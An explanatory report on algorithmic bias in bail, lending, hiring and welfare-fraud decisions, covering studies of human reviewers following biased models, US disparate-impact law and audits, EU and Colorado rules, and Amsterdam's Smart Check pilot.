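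The simulation has to guess what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. It assumes that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, although judges may have noticed something in court that the records leave out. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges with similar cases. Take the earlier example of a lenient judge who releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one who releases 70, and suppose that 27 and 14 of them miss court. The model then chooses 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 16 of those 20 were among the people who missed court, the number falls to

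27 − 16 = 11,

compared with the strict judge's 14, and both have released 70 people. Every outcome in this comparison is known.

But the check works only for jailing people whom a judge released. The 41.9% figure involves releasing people whom judges jailed, so it depends more heavily on the assumption. Both figures also depend on the assumptions that the city follows the ranking exactly and that missed court dates are the right thing to prevent.

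Algorithms do not always predict better than people. Dressel and Farid showed 400 online participants short descriptions of defendants and asked who would commit another crime. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. That paper repeated the experiment and also found a near tie, but algorithms did better than people on three other sets of cases. Their advantage was especially large when participants did not find out after each case whether they had been right, and judges seldom find out that quickly.

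Cofone and Khern-am-nuai present their COMPAS results as a challenge to the idea that AI can improve on human judgment. But their experiments compared models with recorded scores and rearrests, not with judges' decisions.

### Online lenders and loan officers

Mortgage lenders that meet their customers can be compared with "fintech" lenders, which handle applications online. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied loans for which someone other than the lender covers the risk of default. For many US mortgages, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, covers that risk and sets a price for it. If a lender charges a Black borrower more than a non-Black borrower in the same risk category, it can't justify the difference by the risk of default.

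Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than white borrowers with the same risk, which cost them over $450 million a year. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, fintech lenders had about the same gap as other lenders. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, their gaps were smaller for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

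Their 2019 draft was more favorable to algorithms. It estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. It also estimated that minority borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on loans to buy a home, or about $237 in the first year of a $300,000 loan.

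A lending algorithm can charge minority borrowers more even when no loan officer meets them. If it sets higher prices for people who are unlikely to shop around, and minority borrowers have fewer lenders nearby, they will pay more on average. Replacing the loan officer removes one source of discrimination but leaves the lender's incentive to overcharge.

This comparison assumes that lenders have no other legitimate reason for the difference, such as higher costs, and that borrowers with higher rates did not get lower fees in return. It also compares different customers. People who apply online may be better at finding a cheap loan, which may partly explain the smaller gaps at fintech lenders.

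### Judges who see a score

Courts rarely use scores the way the bail simulation does. A judge usually sees a score or a recommendation and can ignore it. Overruling the score may lose the simulated gains, or it may improve on them if the judge has relevant information that the model lacks.

Judges may also react to scores differently depending on the defendant. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, and some of the judges also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending.

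| Defendant | Chance of incarceration without the estimate | With the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Without the risk estimate, judges were harsher on affluent defendants than on poor ones by about 14 percentage points. With it, they were harsher on poor defendants by about 17. Perhaps thinking about risk led them to treat poverty as a sign of danger rather than a reason to assign less blame. Judges may behave differently when a real person's freedom is at stake, but the experiment shows that an audit of the score alone could miss a large disparity in its effects on judges' decisions.

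### One model at many employers

Human employers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one of them wrongly rejects can try another. Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of the suitable applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is

0.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same cutoff and the same information, the chance is 30%. Each employer's error rate is 30% in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference by checking its own decisions.

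A shared model also makes a gap in error rates between groups more serious. If it wrongly rejects 40% of suitable women and 30% of suitable men, all ten companies that use it reject the same people. If recruiters at each company made mistakes at the same rates but independently, almost every suitable applicant would get at least one interview.

Real hiring falls somewhere between these extremes. Human employers share prejudices, and companies that buy the same software may use different cutoffs. But racial discrimination in Kline and colleagues' experiment was concentrated in certain companies, so Black applicants could partly avoid it by applying elsewhere. A biased model used everywhere would remove that option. Such a model would also give regulators one product to fix, whereas they now have to pursue employers one by one. Researchers would have to follow the same applicants across employers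 to find out how often a shared model shuts people out.

### Do human reviewers correct a biased model?

Many companies and regulators rely on a person to review a model's suggestions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 online participants in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose either two white candidates and one from the other group, or one white candidate and two from the other group.

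The researchers simulated the AI recommendations and controlled their bias. They based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked résumés. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favored white candidates | How often people chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| No racial preference | 50% | 48.8% |
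| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

People copied a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favored. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that participants resisted extreme bias, but about nine in ten still followed it. The results for low-status jobs were similar. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted toward them in some conditions.

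However, the participants had little reason to resist the AI's recommendations. The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI did not mean passing over a better one. Each participant also saw at most two sets of biased recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern. The experiment shows that reviewers don't automatically remove a bias, but not that they would reject a clearly stronger Black candidate on a model's recommendation. Most participants were not experienced recruiters. The researchers dropped about 15% of the original trials because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, and others because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526.

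Without AI, these participants showed no significant racial preference, unlike the employers who received fake applications. The participants may have been more careful because they knew they were in a study. An experiment like this can therefore make people look fairer than they are at work, and make AI look worse by comparison.

Wilson and colleagues also had participants take an Implicit Association Test about race and status before choosing candidates. This seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so it is weak support for using such tests as a safeguard. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human reviewer do not solve the problem.

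Reviewers may do better when they have information that the model lacks. In Allegheny County, a technical fault gave child welfare staff wrong risk scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records, while the hiring participants had only a few short résumés.

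### People who learn a model's bias

Working with a biased model may also change how people judge cases on their own. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this with 1,401 participants across several experiments. In one, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time.

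Another 50 people then did the same task with this model. Each time, they answered first, then saw the model's answer and could change their own. They answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the model. While they worked with it, 56.3% of their first answers were "sad", a large effect size of 0.84, and by the last round the figure was 61.4%. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's, so they were not just copying it.

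In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people became more biased after seeing a model's answers, but not significantly more biased after seeing other people's. This was partly because the model's answers were more biased, and partly because participants trusted it more. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model but only 11% of disagreements with a person. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the model was a person, they still picked up its bias, but less of it.

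Another experiment showed participants pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Before and after, participants were given photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterward. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect size for the difference between the groups was 0.46. Some participants may have treated the pictures as information about who does the job, and guessing a stranger's job is very different from hiring someone.

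The same process can also improve people's judgment. When participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their answers by about 2 points, though the shift was about 5 points among people who worked with no other algorithm. Participants also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. Nobody yet knows how long these effects last.

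### Comparing a person, a model and the two together

A model can be more accurate than a person and still make that person's decisions worse. Suppose a model is right in a share *m* of cases. A reviewer keeps a share *k* of its correct answers and fixes a share *c* of its wrong ones. Together they are right in

*m* × *k* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

of cases. If *m* is 80%, *k* is 95% and *c* is 50%, the pair is right 86% of the time. If the reviewer fixes only 15% of the errors, the pair is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a study of liver cancer in which a model made pathologists more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

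Human review can also create a gap in accuracy between groups. If the model is equally accurate for men and women, but the reviewer fixes 50% of its errors about men and 15% of its errors about women, the final decisions are right for 86% of the men and 79% of the women. A fair comparison therefore has to measure the accuracy of the final decisions separately for each group.

The best way to get those measurements is to randomly assign similar cases to a person, a model, or a person who sees the model's output. All three should select the same number of people, since a judge who jails every defendant will have no missed court dates. They should also be judged on an outcome that doesn't favor any of them, which rules out past recruiters' ratings.

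A court may be unwilling to let a model decide alone, but it can still compare judges who see the model's score with judges who don't. The test should last long enough to show whether people start to rely on the model or absorb its bias. A test of a hiring product that many employers use should also record how many suitable applicants get no interview with any employer.

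## Who checks these systems now, and what must they check?

Most checks of these systems are far simpler than a randomized trial, and what a check can find depends on who carries it out.

| Who checks | What they can usually see | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Training data, model and test results | The developer | Amazon's engineers found gender bias in their hiring tool |
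| The buyer | Scores and outcomes for its own cases | The buyer | Rotterdam evaluated its welfare fraud model |
| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract provides | The company under audit | Audits of hiring software in New York City |
| A government agency | What companies submit or the law lets it demand | Taxpayers | NIST tests face recognition algorithms |
| Journalists | Public records and leaks | News organizations and donors | ProPublica analyzed COMPAS scores |
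| Academic researchers | The product's answers to test cases, and occasionally internal records | Universities and grants | *Gender Shades* tested three commercial programs |
| People who sue | Internal documents, if the case gets far enough | The plaintiffs or their lawyers | *Mobley v. Workday* |

An auditor who can only submit test cases can change the name on a résumé and see whether the system's answer changes. Comparing how often the system selects real applicants from each group requires records of its decisions and of each applicant's race or sex. Measuring error rates and calibration also requires data on outcomes, such as who turned out to be good at the job, and measuring amplification requires the training data.

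Developers and large employers are in the best position to check these systems, but they have reasons to keep the results private. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) advises employers to have lawyers direct any analysis of their hiring data, because a candid self-assessment could otherwise become evidence against them. Outsiders may therefore be least likely to see the best-informed checks.

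### The four-fifths rule

The most detailed US rules on checking for bias concern hiring. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines apply to any procedure an employer uses to choose people, including written tests and résumé-screening models. A procedure that has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it.

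The usual first check for adverse impact is the four-fifths rule:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a model selects 90 of 150 white applicants and 36 of 80 Black applicants for interviews. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the ratio is 0.75. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If the model had selected three more Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.81.

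The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide, and the Guidelines let agencies depart from it. If an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 3 of 8 women, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. If a large company hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but chance could hardly explain a gap that size, and the company hired 800 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. The ratio can also be high when failure rates differ widely, if almost everyone passes. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio is 0.92, although the second group fails five times as often.

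Several small gaps can add up. Suppose an employer uses a screening model, then an online test, then an interview, and the impact ratio at each step is 0.85. The ratio for the whole process is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

The Guidelines therefore look first at the total selection process. A vendor that checks only its own screening model would find that it passes.

### Three ways to show that a test is job-related

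An employer can defend a process that has an adverse impact with evidence that the process measures something the job requires. The Guidelines allow three kinds of evidence. The last column of the table gives the number of items each kind of study must document. The counts come from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is highly critical of these requirements.

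| Kind of validity | What the employer has to show | For laboratory technicians | Essential items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or go along with, important parts of how people do the job | Technicians with higher scores make fewer errors | 34 |
| Content | The test is a fair sample of the work | Applicants prepare a specimen on the lab's own equipment | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures a trait that matters for success in the job | A test measures attention to detail, and careful technicians do better work | 25 |

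A model that scores the words in a résumé doesn't test applicants on a sample of the work, and often nobody can name the trait it measures. Its maker will therefore usually have to rely on criterion-related evidence, which shows that scores correlate with some outcome, called the criterion. This evidence is only as good as the criterion. Past hiring decisions are a poor one, and supervisors' ratings are closer to measuring job performance but can be biased too.

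Because employers see job performance only for the people they hired, who tend to have similar scores, the correlation between score and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. The Guidelines require employers to report any adjustment for this. A standard one is

adjusted correlation = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *r* is the correlation among the people hired and *u* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. If *r* is 0.20 and *u* is 2, the adjusted correlation is 0.38. This assumes that scores and performance have the same relationship among rejected applicants, which is exactly what the employer's data can't show.

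### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, in July 2023. Before using such a tool, an employer must get an independent audit of it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit must be no more than a year old and must report impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large gap among the people an employer picks. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews 6.0% of the first group and 4.0% of the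 second, a ratio of about 0.66.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, though someone might cite the ratio in a lawsuit. The law also does not require evidence that the tool predicts job performance, or any comparison by age or disability.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, has no such tool or has decided that the law doesn't apply.

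New York City has not done much to check whether companies comply with Local Law 144. The state comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Independent auditors also have trouble getting the data they need. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked in or studied the field, and heard that employers and software vendors were often reluctant to share data. An auditor may have no financial stake in the company, but the company or its vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

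### The Justice Department's opinion against the Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers some practices with a disparate impact. A court case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
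3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, issued an opinion requested by the EEOC's chair. The office found the Guidelines unconstitutional and interpreted each step in a way that favors employers.

| Issue | Guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel |
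|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of a gap | If the whole process has an adverse impact, the employer examines its parts | The person suing has to prove that a specific practice caused the gap |
| Showing that a practice is job-related | The employer usually needs a validation study | Tests and other requirements are presumed job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary |
| Considering alternatives | The employer looks for them as part of the validation study | The person suing has to prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost |

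The opinion's main argument is that liability for disparate impact pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its leading example is the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a lawsuit. The Court ruled in 2009 that this violated Title VII, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel says this shows that even an unfounded fear of liability can lead to racial discrimination. It also argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, and that ordinary employers cannot understand the rules for validation studies, so they may find it easier to adjust whom they hire.

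A numerical threshold does pressure employers to balance results by race, since it gives them a target they can hit without improving the test. But the Guidelines don't require equal results. An employer can keep a test with a large disparate impact if it has good evidence that the test is job-related. Showing how many employers resort to racial balancing instead would take data on their behavior, but the opinion offers only court cases and legal arguments.

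The argument for disparate impact liability starts with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 decision in which the Supreme Court first recognized it. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The trial court still found no intent to discriminate, so the workers would have lost if they had needed to prove it.

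Proving intent is harder still when a model makes the recommendation. Amazon's hiring tool penalized the word "women's", which it could do without anyone at the company wanting to hire fewer women. The Office of Legal Counsel would treat a disparity mainly as a clue to intentional discrimination, so an employer that sincerely believed in such a tool would have a strong defense. The EEOC's new enforcement plan gives less weight to disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, denounced the plan and emphasized that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

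Under the opinion, an employer's refusal to switch to an equally accurate model with less disparate impact can be evidence that it meant to discriminate. But the opinion also says that a neutral policy is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that switches models to narrow a racial gap could therefore face a claim from the group that loses places. It would be safer if it could show that it chose the model for another reason, such as lower cost, but then it has little incentive to look for less discriminatory models.

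### Which rules still apply?

Employers can still lose disparate impact cases because the opinion "does not have the force and effect of law", according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency cannot remove it. Workers and state agencies can bring cases, and courts can reject the opinion's reasoning.

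Federal enforcement has changed much more. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also dropped them. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the office that manages the federal workforce removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules, effective July 31, 2026, but federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

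The EEOC plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Guidelines. Its published schedule projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October, the agency had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

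Withdrawing the Guidelines would also have a drawback for employers. The National Law Review describes the Guidelines as a safe harbor because they set out what evidence would justify a test. Without them, an employer could still have to prove that a screening model is job-related but would have no official standard for doing so. Courts may continue to apply the same principles, which draw on decades of research and Supreme Court decisions.

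### Losing the records needed for a check

Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing how many people from each group applied and how many the employer selected. The Guidelines require employers to keep these records, along with their validation studies. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) explains that the EEOC plans to end this requirement through a separate rule, which must go through public comment. The agency expected to publish the proposal in July 2026.

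In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) argued that the burden of employers' annual reports on their workforce outweighed the benefits, since employers had to file them whether or not anyone suspected a violation. It estimated the burden at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year. On December 8, the commission voted to end the reports, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026).

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, says some companies used the figures to favor women and minorities, and that the agency can still subpoena data when it investigates. Kotagal, who voted against the change, said, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Karla Gilbride, a former EEOC general counsel, told NPR that the reports helped investigators decide which employers to look at first. Subpoenas can't do this, because the agency has to choose an employer before it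 can demand the employer's data.

Applicant records matter more for testing a hiring model, though. The annual reports leave out the people a company turned away, so they can't show whether a screening tool rejected one group more often. Employers that stop recording applicants' race and sex may save some paperwork, but they will also find it harder to defend a tool that treats every group equally.

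### What the courts have decided about Workday

Lawsuits can give outsiders access that companies would otherwise refuse. The leading US case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday denies that its products discriminate.

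The rulings so far concern whom Mobley can sue and on what grounds. In July 2024, the judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact. She also ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, so other vendors can't assume that only their customers will be liable for the results. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claims. In June 2026, she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

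None of these rulings found that the software discriminated against anyone. A biased tool could explain why an applicant was rejected from more than 100 jobs, but so could strong competition or a poor match between the applicant and the jobs. To tell which, someone would have to compare how the tool treated applicants with similar qualifications at each employer, because employers may use different settings.

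The Justice Department's opinion is likely to affect only part of the case. It explicitly excludes age discrimination, which a different statute covers, and it interprets federal rather than California law. It is more likely to affect the race claim under Title VII. If the court adopted the opinion's reading, Mobley would have to identify the specific practice that caused a racial gap and prove that an equally effective alternative existed. He would find it very hard to do either without access to the software and to data on other applicants.

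### Colorado and the European Union

Some governments have tried to make companies look for bias before anyone sues. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. In 2026, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops that duty. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in Colorado, but it mostly works after harm has occurred and depends on someone noticing the harm.

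The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is broader. The uses it classes as high-risk include hiring, credit scoring, grading exams, deciding who gets welfare benefits and some police work. Developers must examine their data for bias, test their systems, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

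Developers will carry out the required assessment themselves for most uses on the list, with outside bodies involved mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition. The EU's assessment is much broader than New York City's, which covers only one narrow set of ratios but must be done by an outsider. A developer knows its system best, so self-assessment can be thorough, but regulators will need the staff and expertise to notice when it isn't.

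EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of data about race, ethnicity, health and some other sensitive traits, which makes it hard to compare results between groups. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must limit who can see the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The restriction doesn't cover sex or social class, but developers still have to find or collect that data, and class is seldom recorded.

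## Who should judge whether a prediction is valid, and by what criteria?

A law can require a company to measure bias without specifying how much bias, or error of any kind, is acceptable. Somebody has to decide that, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s that the decision can't be based on data alone.

In 1953, Richard Rudner made what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so anyone who accepts a claim has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

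It applies directly to a fraud score. Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a welfare application is fraudulent. Let *H* be the harm of investigating an honest applicant and *M* the harm of missing a fraud. An investigation prevents an expected harm of *p* × *M* and causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*, so it does more good than harm if

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *M*).

The table shows what could happen to 1,000 applications, 30 of them fraudulent.

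| Cutoff | Right if | Frauds caught | Honest applicants investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Missing a fraud is four times as bad as a wrongful investigation | 24 | 44 |
| 50% | The two are equally bad | 13 | 7 |
| 80% | A wrongful investigation is four times as bad as missing a fraud | 5 | 1 |

A data scientist can fill in the last two columns, but choosing a row means comparing two kinds of harm, which testing can't do.

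Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A data scientist could likewise give the city the scores and let it choose a cutoff. That is good practice, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the claim that an application has a 30% chance of being fraudulent could also be wrong. Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values are needed even in the internal stages of research. Her best-known example is a study of dioxin, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Fraud labels have borderline cases too. A missing bank statement may be an attempt to hide money or an oversight, and whoever labels such cases has to choose which to assume.

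Douglas thinks scientists' values can affect how much evidence is enough, but can't serve as evidence. For example, an official's desire for a fraud model to work is not evidence that it does.

The same reasoning applies to whether a model is worth trying at all. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which models did poorly at predicting how children's lives would turn out. Policies could be less effective if policymakers wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, but wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could harm the people a program is meant to help and waste public money. Given these risks, the paper treats the results as an important caution for algorithmic policies.

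### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud detector

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on city records and interviews with the people involved. The city's caseworkers decided which applications looked suspicious, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped that a model would flag fewer people and find more errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

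The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The team chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Staff would check every application the model flagged, and a person would make the final decision.

The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports, which analyzed the model, calculated several for its first version.

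| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Of those flagged, share flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Of all applicants, share flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who didn't need investigating, share flagged wrongly | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and everyone else by the other three. Officials chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

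An applicant who didn't need investigating would probably care more about the last row. The figures imply that this group included 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others. Even if the city had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, which sounds fair, the risk of being wrongly flagged for someone who didn't need investigating would still have been about 26% for Dutch people and 35% for others.

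In the fall of 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others who represented them. Its members were skeptical. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Anke van der Vliet recalled. Their criticism led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but they remained skeptical after two more meetings. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. The council considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

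The city went ahead and ran the model on about a year of recent applications, then had staff reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few institutions do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

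To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the rest, they did the opposite. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, were now at a greater disadvantage. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city approved a live trial.

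### What happened in the pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed: it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Chance may explain some of this reversal. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, for example, a gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women equally. But a result this uncertain couldn't rule out bias either. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

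The excess of flags probably had a simpler cause. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If scores were accurate for data in which half the cases needed investigating, but the true share was 7%, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of only

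(0.56 ÷ 0.44 × 0.07 ÷ 0.93) ÷ (1 + 0.56 ÷ 0.44 × 0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 9%.

The formula for weighing harms justifies that cutoff only if missing a case is about ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation. A cutoff of 0.56 appears to treat the two as nearly equal. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff would have fixed the excess of flags but not the reversal of the bias.

De Koning and some colleagues wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications themselves.

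### Leaving it to technical experts

A mistake like the low cutoff is hard to see without training in statistics, which is a good reason to have specialists judge models. They can also check for errors in the code and for test data that leaked into training. Neighboring Rotterdam has used specialists this way since 2022 through its Algoritmeadviesraad, an advisory board of academic experts on algorithms.

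Amsterdam had plenty of expert advice, though. Its data protection officer, a commission on personal data and Deloitte all approved Smart Check, while an outside researcher, Sennay Ghebreab, warned that past investigations would pass on old biases. Experts also differ in what they know. Marin-Llobet and colleagues complain that psychologists who study hidden prejudice had no part in designing the training meant to make language models less biased. And expertise can't settle how many wrongful investigations are acceptable for each fraud detected. If specialists choose the cutoff, they apply their own view of that trade-off, usually without anyone noticing.

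### Independent auditors

Outsiders may ask questions that a project's own team overlooks. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how reporters at Lighthouse Reports tested the city's model for its treatment of parents, which the city had never checked. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to the city, which returned the totals. This was a sensible compromise, although the reporters had to trust those totals.

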